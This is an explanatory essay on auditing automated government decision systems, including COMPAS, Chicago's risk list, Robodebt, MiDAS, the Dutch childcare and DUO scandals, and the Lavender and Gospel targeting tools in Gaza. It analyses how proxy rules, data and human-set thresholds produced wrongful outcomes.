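Dressel and Farid's experiment can't show that COMPAS is equivalent to a two-question rule. They fitted their rule to later arrests rather than COMPAS scores, so it is an alternative to COMPAS, not a surrogate for it. The rule and COMPAS are each wrong about roughly 35 people in 100. If they are wrong about the same 35, they make identical predictions, but if their errors don't overlap, they disagree about 70 in 100. The accuracy figures are the same in both cases, so one would have to compare the predictions person by person, as with the 1,000 people above. For a court choosing what to buy, equal accuracy is still a strong argument for the rule that everybody can read.

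Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to recover the formula itself, again with data from Broward County. Northpointe's guide for practitioners printed a formula for its violence score. It multiplies five quantities by weights and adds them up: the defendant's age, the age at first arrest, and three subscales covering past violence, work and education, and past failures to comply with supervision. Only the two ages lower the score, so at any age the lowest scores should belong to people on their first arrest with nothing else counting against them. If the printed formula is right, those scores should form a straight line when plotted against age.

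Rudin and colleagues estimate that the raw violence score falls steeply with age until about 22 and then flattens in stages, at about 35 and 48. Going from 18 to 30 lowers the score by about 1.3, while going from 50 to 62 lowers it by only 0.3. They fitted this curve to just 92 people and call it a conjecture, but another team also found that youth counts heavily. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) reports that Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin attributed roughly 60% of the violence score to age and found that 18-year-olds scored on average twice as high as 40-year-olds. A judge who regards youth as a reason for leniency may not realize that it raises the score.

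Northpointe replied that its guide gave a "clearly informal description" and was not the place to discuss how it transformed the variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote this reply and respond, "It is an equation!" Northpointe had come close to admitting that the printed formula was incomplete, but it had not published the right one.

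The two sides also disagreed about the number of inputs. Rudin and colleagues say the violence score uses up to 26 questionnaire items, while the company counts six inputs. Those six may be totals made from such items, but the company's reply doesn't list them, and the printed formula has only five terms.

The reconstruction went less well for criminal history. Rudin and colleagues had none of the defendants' answers to the 12 questions on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. They had also counted criminal charges, but Northpointe told them that COMPAS counts arrests. The pattern was clearer when they counted arrests instead. A surrogate can fail simply because the investigator counts something differently from the system.

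The missing answers matter because one fact can stand in for another. ProPublica fitted a model to the COMPAS scores and found that race helped predict them even after accounting for age, sex and criminal record. Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis and got the same result, but the analysis assumed that the score changed with age in a straight line, and the Black defendants in the data tended to be younger. After they subtracted their own age curve from the general score, adding race barely improved the predictions, and the typical error of one model fell only from 0.520 to 0.506. For each model that used race, they found one without it that was almost as accurate. This doesn't show that COMPAS is free of racial bias, since the missing answers about work and money may be related to race. But it shows why even a good surrogate can't prove which facts a system uses. Proving that requires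 the code, or a test that changes one fact and leaves the others alone.

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was refused parole after an error on his COMPAS form. He found the wrong entry but could not show that it had changed his score. Running the form twice, with and without the error, might have helped him. Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and logic. If so, an official could have run that test.

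COMPAS is the standard example in debates about fairness in machine learning, though Rudin and colleagues describe it as the product of long sociological study. They report that Northpointe called it a logistic regression with a small set of transformed variables. If the company fitted the weights to data, COMPAS is a machine-learning model, but a small one. Judges and defendants could not read it because of a trade-secret claim, and calling it a complex AI makes this secrecy look like a technical problem.

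### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 the Chicago police began scoring people on their risk of becoming a "party to violence" (shooting someone or being shot) within 18 months. The department called the first five versions of the model the Strategic Subject List. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the eight facts that version 5 used: age at latest arrest, times shot, times a victim of assault or battery, arrests for violence, arrests for illegal weapons, arrests for drugs, gang affiliation, and whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling.

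Everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, nearly 400,000 people. That could include someone arrested once for a nonviolent misdemeanor, but not a gunshot victim whom the police had never arrested. The model also treated arrests the same whether or not they led to a conviction.

Younger people got higher scores. The inspector general says that age may have affected individual scores significantly but does not say by how much. The city published data on most of the people it scored, so an outsider could estimate age's weight with a surrogate model. The estimate should use age at latest arrest, as the original model did, rather than current age. The original model scored a 22-year-old whose last arrest came at 19 as a 19-year-old. The police also left all the scores unchanged from August 2016 to January 2019.

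The inspector general found other faults just by examining the data. Some people were recorded as having more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten, which is impossible, and some were recorded as committing crimes after they died. A district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data marked 16.3% as confirmed members. The only training material for commanders described version 3 and said the score counted times a person was arrested with other people at risk, which was no longer true by version 5.

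The department had hired the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to evaluate the model. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND reported on version 1 in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). People on the list were no more or less likely than a comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. These results are weak support for a program meant partly to protect the people on the list. The police responded that they were already using version 5, but according to the inspector general, nobody evaluated versions 2 through 5.

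Yet the scores affected how the police treated people. In 2015, officers began to mention them in arrest reports, and commanders could use them as one of ten criteria when choosing repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that police used them to pick people for targeted busts.

The score had eight inputs and went more than two years without an update. The ACLU of Illinois called the scores the work of "secret, sophisticated predictive policing databases", which was fair about the secrecy but overstated the sophistication. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model and calculated the scores, and as late as August 2019 the police had not received the model from them. Any officer could look up a person's score, but the department could not recalculate it. The department ended the program that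 November.

### Detention advice and student records

Administrative records can show how officials changed a system's answers, which its formula may not show. When ICE arrests someone, an officer runs the Risk Classification Assessment, which uses points to rate the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding. The tool then recommends whether to detain the person during the immigration case, and an officer and a supervisor decide. In 2017 ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release.

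That change became evidence in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a 2020 federal lawsuit against ICE's New York field office. The plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained ICE's own data. From 2013 to June 2017, the office released about 47% of the people the tool rated low-risk. From then until September 2019, it released 3%. Both figures cover only people the tool rated low-risk, so a rise in dangerous arrestees can't easily explain the drop. In May 2020, Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction after finding that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the office had a policy of denying release to nearly everyone.

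An investigator who fitted a surrogate model only to recommendations made after 2017 would find that the tool never recommended release, even for people with the cleanest records. She could learn from a change log that somebody had deleted release from the possible recommendations. Without the log, she might think the risk formula was just very cautious.

In spring 2025 thousands of foreign students learned that ICE had terminated their records in SEVIS, the database that tracks whether they comply with the terms of their stay. It was natural to suspect that AI had selected the records, because the news site Axios had reported in March that the State Department was using AI to find students whose visas it could revoke, in an effort called "Catch and Revoke".

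The government described something simpler in court. In *Patel v. Lyons*, a case before Judge Ana Reyes in Washington, ICE official Andre Watson testified that a team of 10 to 20 people had run the names of about 1.3 million students through the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's crime database, and got about 6,400 hits. This was name matching, so an investigator should ask whether anyone also compared dates of birth.

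Officials could learn little about a student from even a correct match. The plaintiff, Akshar Patel, was in the database because of a reckless-driving charge that had since been dropped. Officials themselves did the damage by deciding that a match was enough reason to terminate a record. In late April, after judges around the country had ordered ICE to restore many of the records, the government said it would reinstate students while it wrote a policy.

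Watson's testimony covers only the students found by that search, not the people whose visas the State Department revoked over their political activity. Reports that AI was used to choose those people may be accurate.

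## Testing a welfare rule against the facts it stands for

A match in the FBI's crime database showed only that a student's name was in it, not that he had broken the terms of his stay. An investigator who has recovered a rule can look for gaps like this without statistics. She writes down the fact that decides the case under the law and what the system measures, then looks for people for whom the two differ.

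*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron 2021) describes how Arkansas in 2016 stopped sending nurses to judge how much home care disabled people needed and used software instead. That need was supposed to decide the care each person got, and one of the software's inputs was whether the person had "foot problems". The software cut the care of an amputee, whose missing foot did not count as a foot problem. Officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked, but anyone could have thought to test it on an amputee's case without knowing that.

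She should take the decisive fact from the statute, because an agency's guidance may have replaced it with the proxy. She also needs to know what happens to a person the proxy gets wrong. An innocent person gets a debt if the proxy settles the case, but a visit from an inspector if it only picks people for a check. The visit is less serious as long as the inspector is fair and the visits don't fall mostly on one group.

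### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. By law, a person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, and they reported their earnings fortnightly. The tax office had wage figures from employers that covered a longer period, often a whole year. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. Where the average was higher, the system treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

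Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly reporting zero earnings each time. Her wages for the year come to A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, let the benefit fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above an allowance of A$100 a fortnight.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
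|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assigns | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| On benefit? | No | Yes |
| Correct cut to her benefit | – | A$0 |
| Cut based on the average | – | A$450 |

The average exceeds the allowance by A$900, and the A$450 is half of that. Over 13 fortnights, it adds up to a debt of A$5,850, none of which she owes.

The same rule could also miss a real overpayment. If a man is on benefit all year and hides A$2,600 in wages from a single fortnight, his average is A$100 a fortnight, which is within the allowance, so averaging finds no debt. The average is exactly right for someone with the same pay every fortnight, so an auditor who tested the rule only on people with steady pay would have found nothing wrong with it.

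People on benefits often don't have steady jobs. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, writes in The Conversation that averaging is particularly unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Australia's tax year starts in July, so a student who begins a course in February may have worked full time for the first half of the same tax year, as the woman in the example did.

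Before using the average to calculate a debt, the system sent the recipient a letter pointing out that the tax office's information differed from hers and asking her to confirm or update her income. If she didn't answer, or sent too little proof, the system used the average as her income and sent her a bill.

This reversed the burden of proof. A government that claims a debt normally has to show that the debt exists, but here recipients had to show that it didn't. They might need payslips or bank statements from years earlier, since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year. The woman in the example would have had to prove that she earned nothing in the fortnights that mattered, when she would have had no payslips.

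According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Who knew that averaging was unlawful

The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and the law. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), reprints conclusions about each department from a chapter that the royal commission had kept confidential.

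In 2014 Social Services obtained legal advice that using averages to calculate entitlement might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 Human Services sent a briefing to Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister. As the royal commission read it, the briefing acknowledged that averaging would need new legislation and was likely to get people's fortnightly income wrong. It also linked averaging to a plan for 866,857 checks and savings of about A$1 billion. In March a Cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

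By the end of May 2017, the tribunal that hears welfare appeals had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The government could have appealed to get a court to settle the question, but it neither appealed nor changed the system.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in early 2017 and asked Social Services for its legal advice. The department sent the 2014 advice with a new, more favorable one, and falsely claimed that the 2014 advice had been about a different proposal. The royal commission found that the new advice was wrong and resulted from pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating within the law, and it continued for more than two years. In September 2019 the government's own Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply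 with the law, and in November the government conceded a test case.

Views of what officials intended changed as more evidence came out, and each was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first class action settlement in 2021, he wrote that ministers and senior officials should have seen that averaging was unreliable, but that he had little evidence they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. He recalled the saying that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. Two years later Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission and had many thousands of internal documents, reported "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

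The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first decided to take no action. The NACC's inspector then found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a new inquiry began in April 2025. In March 2026 the NACC found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because the key admissions they and others had made to the inquiry are not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

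The other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, were cleared of corrupt conduct. Holmes had concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading "but chose to stay silent", and that she told the consultancy PwC not to deliver a report on the scheme, which her department then paid for in full. PwC gave the anti-corruption investigators eight documents when they asked for its records, and none recorded such an instruction. A critic quoted by The Point (2026) complained that "the architects of Robodebt are still sitting pretty". The corruption finding rests on a statutory definition and doesn't settle whether ministers and department heads did their jobs properly.

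The government has paid much more than the officials have. Under the 2021 settlement it paid A$112 million on top of cancelling the debts and refunding what it had collected. Gordon Legal, the claimants' law firm, appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the royal commission found new evidence. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs, on 23 June 2026. Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who asked for an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028.

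About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average is about A$3,800 each. The newspaper puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well over twice the savings in the 2015 briefing. The summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) lists "ministerial incompetence" and "knowledge of or reckless indifference to" the unlawfulness among the case's subjects. Murphy's earlier judgment had given much less support to a finding of such knowledge or indifference.

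The government mostly did not call the scheme AI. Its official name was the Online Compliance Intervention, and the court calls it "automated". Critics nicknamed it Robodebt, and later commentators often listed it among AI failures. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, has an entry for it. Like BOSCO in Spain, Robodebt applied a written rule, but its rule contradicted the statute.

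There is no sign that the AI label helped anyone avoid scrutiny. Officials hid income averaging by leaving it out of a Cabinet paper and giving the Ombudsman a false account of legal advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. That would have worked well here, because anyone who had the rule could have found the flaw with simple arithmetic.

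### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using an automated system, MiDAS, in October 2013. Under state law, fraud required intent, so a claimant who made an honest mistake might have to repay money but had not committed fraud. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between a claimant's account and other records, such as an employer's. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. If she didn't reply within ten days, or picked certain answers, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any official reading the file. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take the total from her wages and tax refunds.

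A claimant can have a discrepancy in her record and leave the agency's questionnaire unanswered without having committed fraud. Her employer may have entered the wrong date, or she may have misunderstood a question about her last day of work. She may never have seen the questionnaire, because the agency sent many to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found new jobs.

In the federal suit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants also alleged that MiDAS spread quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Robodebt averaged income in the same way, but over a longer period. A man who earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then claims benefits for the other seven, appears to have earned $600 in every week. Under Robodebt he would have received a false debt, and in Michigan he could also receive a false finding that he had lied.

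The most quoted figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its decisions were wrong. It comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 fraud findings that the computer made alone, of which the agency reversed 20,965. A fuller review covered 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The agency reversed about 85% of the 40,195 that the computer made alone and about 44% of the 22,589 in which an employee played some part.

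None of these figures is an error rate for unemployment claims in general, because the reviews covered only people the agency had accused of fraud. Some of those people may still have been overpaid by honest mistake. The gap between 85% and 44% also doesn't prove that employees halved the errors, since the cases that reached them may have been different. But a 44% error rate is still terrible for fraud findings, and it is hard to blame on automation alone.

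Claimants sued in federal court in 2015 in *Zynda*, and a 2017 settlement required the agency to review its fraud findings and repay people it had wrongly accused. In another case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state argued that it did not have to pay damages for violating its own constitution. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected that argument in July 2022, and in October the state agreed to pay $20 million.

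The claimants' lawyers called the process "robo-adjudication", and the AI label came mostly from later commentary. No part of the fraud process described above needs a fitted model. Calo and Citron, who mention Michigan among many American examples, believe that programmers of benefit systems put in wrong rules more often through mistakes or inattention than through malice. That may explain a faulty average, but it explains less convincingly why silence was treated as proof of intent, since somebody had to choose that rule.

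### How much of the Dutch childcare scandal was the algorithm

The Dutch tax office used a machine-learning model to look for errors in childcare benefits, so the AI label is more accurate here than in Australia or Michigan, but it is also easier to overstate the model's role. The tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or imposed ruinous debts on them, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was one cause, along with investigations of whole groups of parents, a rule that made parents repay everything after a small shortfall, and the law the tax office was applying.

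The tax office used the model from 2013 to 2020. It had fitted the model to past applications that staff had found correct or incorrect. Each month the model scored applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores without knowing what had raised them. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The legal test was whether a parent had used registered childcare and paid her share of the cost, and nationality is not evidence of either. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

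The group investigations did not depend on that model. A special team looked for childcare agencies that might be helping parents to cheat. In 2014, while investigating an agency in Eindhoven, the tax office stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used it. The tax office used being a customer of a suspected agency as a proxy for fraud. Even a parent with perfect records lost her benefit and then had to prove that she deserved it.

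The repayment rule made small shortfalls expensive. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000. The benefit covers €11,000 and the parent has to pay the other €1,000, but she can only prove that she paid €600. If the tax office recalculated the benefit on the €11,600 she can prove, she would have to return about €370. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to return the full €11,000, although her child had been in care all year.

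The tax office maintained that the law left it no choice. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed for years, but in October 2019 it decided that the same law allowed proportionate repayment. Parliament had made matters worse by having the tax office pay the benefit in advance, based on estimates, and by writing no general exception for hardship. Parents had often spent the money on childcare long before they learned that they owed it back.

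These causes can't be given percentages that add up to 100, because each made the others worse. An investigator can instead ask what would have happened without each one. The Eindhoven families would still have lost their benefits without the model. Without the all-or-nothing repayment rule, a parent flagged by the model and missing a €400 receipt would have owed about €370. So that rule explains most of the debt of parents whose records were real but incomplete. It explains less about parents whose payments stopped on suspicion alone, for whom the group investigations matter more.

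The model helps explain which parents were checked. Selecting people for their nationality is a serious wrong in itself, even when the check finds nothing and costs them nothing. But a perfectly fair model would have sent a different set of parents to the same repayment rule. Parliament's 2020 inquiry accordingly blamed ministers, officials, legislators and the courts, and it is hard to argue that the algorithm gave any of them an excuse.

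According to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*, a state commission set up after the scandal advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services, because filters such as postcode, income and education can easily introduce forbidden distinctions. This advice is mostly about how people are selected for checks, so following it would have spared some parents a check but would not have reduced the €11,000 bill.

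### Student grants and distance from home

The commission also cited DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO sends inspectors to check that they live where they say. From 2012 to 2023, it chose students for these checks with the help of a risk score. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) lists the three facts the score used: students scored higher for being in vocational education, being younger, and living closer to their parents.

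Each part of this heuristic has some common sense behind it. It is easy, for example, to pretend to live at an aunt's house around the corner. But the law requires only that the student live at the registered address. An 18-year-old at a vocational college who rents a room two streets from her parents complies with the law, yet she gets a high score on all three counts. A 25-year-old university student who is registered in a distant city but sleeps at her parents' house gets a low score, even though she is breaking the law.

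The score did not include students' origin, but it did include their distance from their parents, which is related to origin. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* reports that students with a migration background tend to live closer to their parents, according to figures from Statistics Netherlands. A rule that sends more inspectors to students who live near their parents will therefore send more of them to these students, whether or not they cheat more. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, meaning that a neutral criterion puts one group at a disadvantage without enough justification. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) reports that the system also discriminated by socio-economic status.

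DUO had never properly evaluated the score, so it could not supply the justification. When journalists revealed in 2023 how often students with a migration background faced these checks, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, switched to a random sample. Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm* quotes him calling it "undoubtedly less effective". He may have been right, but DUO had mostly visited students with high scores, so it knew very little about cheating among the rest. Random checks would let it find out whether the score worked.

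The score was only the first step in the selection. PwC, the consultancy that investigated for the ministry, found that the way staff then chose students for closer review added to the discrimination. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that this led to more checks in areas where many immigrants lived. Staff also considered whether a student lived in a student house, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). Students' backgrounds may affect whether they rent a room in a student house or stay with relatives, so this seemingly reasonable criterion could also discriminate indirectly.

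PwC had no reliable figures on the students' origins, and the journalists had relied on surnames and lawyers' impressions. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit that examines such systems, then obtained data from Statistics Netherlands on more than 250,000 students. The data confirmed the disparity. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that even among students with low risk scores, those of non-European descent got more visits than others, which surnames could not have revealed.

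If the score had been the only cause, students with the same score would have received visits at about the same rate, whatever their origin. The "low risk" category is broad, so students in it may have had somewhat different scores, but the result fits PwC's finding that staff made the selection more unequal. Fixing the formula alone would not have removed the inequality that staff added.

The inspectors' conclusions were not very reliable either. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that students won one in four court cases over reclaimed grants, and that 98% of the cases involved students with a migration background. People who go to court aren't typical of everyone DUO accused, so the error rate across all its findings could be higher or lower than a quarter. DUO's losses in court still mean that a visit could do lasting damage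 to an honest student.

The cabinet apologized in March 2024. That November the government set aside €61 million to return reclaimed grants and fines to more than 10,000 students whom DUO had selected with the risk profile. It did not make them prove that they had lived at the right address. This is generous to any who had cheated, but it spares students from having to reconstruct where they lived in 2014, the kind of proof people had to supply under Robodebt. Officials and reporters mostly called the system an algorithm or a risk profile, and both names were accurate.

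### What the audits could see

All of these investigations depended on what somebody gave them or what they had the power to demand.

| Who looked | What they could see | What they missed or could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017 | How Robodebt treated recipients, and the legal advice that officials handed over | That the method was unlawful |
| Royal commission, 2023 | Internal documents and witnesses from both departments | Whether the conduct met the legal definition of corruption |
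| Michigan's unemployment agency | Its own fraud findings, case by case | Errors in decisions that involved no accusation of fraud |
| Dutch data protection authority, 2020 | Which personal data the tax office used to select parents | Whether the repayment rule was fair, which was outside its remit |
| Algorithm Audit, 2024 | Scores and visits for large groups of students, by origin | Whether a particular student had cheated |

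The Ombudsman's mistake would have been the easiest to avoid. One invented case, such as the woman with half a year's wages, would have shown that averaging could produce debts that people didn't owe. The Ombudsman could have asked the department which section of the law allowed that. It could also have asked for the instructions behind the 2014 legal advice, which would have shown that the advice was about the same scheme. The royal commission found that officials had deliberately withheld those instructions. Auditors should always ask what question a legal opinion was written to answer.

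An invented case could have shown that an honest student might get a high score at DUO, but not that visits fell more heavily on one group at every level of the score. Finding that required data on students' origins, which DUO did not use in its score and which an agency may have good legal reasons not to collect. Statistics Netherlands already held this data and could link it to the students' files. An auditor elsewhere who suspects the same problem can ask a national statistics office for the same help before trying to guess people's origins from their names.

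## Finding the human settings in military targeting tools

An auditor can test a welfare rule by looking for people it misclassified. Mistakes are harder to find when a rule is used to choose whom to kill, and harder still when the people who apply it also decide how to count the dead. For its drone strikes, the United States reportedly had one crude rule for choosing targets and another for counting the dead, and both could be described without the word "AI".

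MERIP, a Middle East research group, explains that attackers in a "personality strike" knew whom they were aiming at. In a "signature strike", they fired at groups of men whose behavior fitted a pattern they associated with terrorism, without knowing who the men were. Common Dreams' *Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About* (2013) quotes Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, telling an interviewer the standard for choosing targets: "The definition is a male between the ages of 20 and 40." The American military now has targeting software such as Maven, but people can apply the rule Munter described without any software.

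The rule for counting the dead was similar. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the Obama administration in effect counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant, unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* quotes the passage and notes that military doctrine does not define "military-age male". In parts of Afghanistan, "fighting-age" could mean any male from 15 to 70.

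Suppose a missile kills one militant, three farmers and a child. Four of the dead are civilians, but the rule counts only the child as a civilian. Officials who relied on such records would think their strikes were fairly accurate and would have no reason to look for the civilian deaths the rule missed.

The White House denied the practice in 2013 and again in 2016. Both times it said it did not deem "all" military-aged males near a target to be combatants, which would be true even if it deemed most of them combatants. The Intercept's *Obama Administration Finally Releases Its Dubious Drone Death Toll* (2016) reports that former officials had just told the Los Angeles Times that the practice was real and had continued until recently. The government reportedly cut back on signature strikes in 2013, but Common Dreams' *6 Months After Obama Promised to Divulge More on Drones* (2013) notes that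 the government's new guidelines did not necessarily rule them out. To settle the matter, an investigator would need each strike's file, showing what the attackers knew about each man beforehand and how they classified him afterwards.

### Lavender and the word "database"

Israel's tools in Gaza are more complicated. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel's military used software to help find people and buildings to bomb. Most of the detail comes from six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine's investigation *'Lavender'* (2024). They said a program called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

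On-the-record statements support some of this. In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a university lecture about a tool "for finding new terrorists". His slides, which +972 Magazine obtained, show a program that takes data on known Hamas operatives, learns their characteristics and rates other people by their similarity to them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he told the audience. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had described such a "target machine" in a 2021 book, where his examples of incriminating facts included changing phones every few months and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

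Human Rights Watch believes the tool in the lecture was either Lavender or another program built on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive-unlabeled learning. An ordinary model, like the insulation analyst's, learns from examples of both outcomes. An army has files on some militants (the positive examples) but no list of confirmed civilians. Everyone else is unlabeled, including militants the army doesn't know about. If a program treated all unlabeled people as civilians, it would learn to give those militants low scores.

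One common correction accounts for members of an armed group whom the army hasn't identified. Suppose 25,000 of 500,000 men belong to the group, and the army has files on 5,000 of those members. The program finds 1,000 men who share some pattern, such as frequent changes of phone, and the army has files on 100 of them as members. If the known members are typical, the army has files on one member in five, so there should be about 500 members among the 1,000 men. A man who fits the pattern then has a 50% chance of being a member, although the army has files on only 10% of these men.

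The correction fails if the known members aren't typical. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If so, the army probably learned the pattern from more important men and used it to look for their juniors. Another source, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team had also labeled civil defense workers "Hamas operatives". A model fitted to those labels would give high scores to civilians who communicate as rescue workers do. Testing the model against the same labels would not reveal the mistake.

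The military denies most of this account. Its statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) calls Lavender "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on militants. It also denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. The military repeats its description of Lavender on a web page that it updated in October 2026 (IDF, 2024). It says there that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives, and that inclusion cannot be the only reason for making someone a target.

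As with the American visa database, calling Lavender a database doesn't establish how it works, because a column can hold a score that a model calculated. The denial that Lavender makes predictions goes further, and is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture unless the lecturer was describing a different tool or one that the army had since dropped.

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that analysts may instead specify the attributes of a Hamas member, and the software then finds everyone who has them. Lavender would then be a written rule applied to a large database. The lecture and the officers' accounts fit a trained model better, so Lavender's score probably came from machine learning.

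### What moving the threshold does

Even with a real model, people set the score at which someone became a target. B. told +972 Magazine that superiors kept shouting for more targets, and that on days with too few, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times, he said, a wider definition brought in police officers and civil defense personnel.

Lavender's true error rates are not public, so the numbers below are invented. They use the same 500,000 men, of whom 25,000 are members and 475,000 are not.

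| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Members on the list | 20,000 (80% of members) | 22,500 (90% of members) |
| Non-members on the list | 9,500 (2% of non-members) | 23,750 (5% of non-members) |
| Total names | 29,500 | 46,250 |
| Share of names that are wrong | 32% | 51% |

A false-alarm rate of 2% puts many non-members on the list because there are 19 of them for every member. At the higher threshold, the model classifies about 97% of all the men correctly, but almost a third of its list is wrong. If an officer asks for more targets on a slow day and the threshold is lowered, the list gains 16,750 names. Most are civilians, since 14,250 of those men (85%) are not members.

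The officers' figure for Lavender was better than those in either column. They said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found 90% of them correct. The army then approved the list for general use. With 10% of names wrong, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked.

The real number may have been higher. A check like this is valid only for the threshold in use when staff drew the sample, and the list was probably longest when the threshold was low. The result also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the test as one of "affiliation with Hamas". Hamas has a government in Gaza as well as an armed wing, so a police officer on the government's payroll could pass that test without belonging to the armed wing.

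### The Gospel and Where's Daddy?

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings as targets. The military promoted it openly at first. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes a statement of 2 November 2023 in which the army's spokesperson said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Earlier that year Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that an AI-assisted "machine" produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war. In the past, the army had sometimes found only 50 a year in Gaza.

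The IDF stressed how quickly the Gospel helped to produce targets when it was presenting the tool as an achievement. In answering critics, it now describes the Gospel as a technical tool that suggests which objects an analyst should research. It says the analyst must examine each suggestion independently and another officer must approve it. The two descriptions are compatible, since a tool that suggests buildings quickly also helps to produce targets quickly.

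Anonymous sources told +972 Magazine that the Gospel recommended the homes of suspected militants as targets, and that the staff who prepared targets were judged by how many they produced. Human Rights Watch found less information about the Gospel than about Lavender. It thinks the Gospel probably also uses positive-unlabeled learning, but this inference is weaker because no lecture like the one from Unit 8200 supports it.

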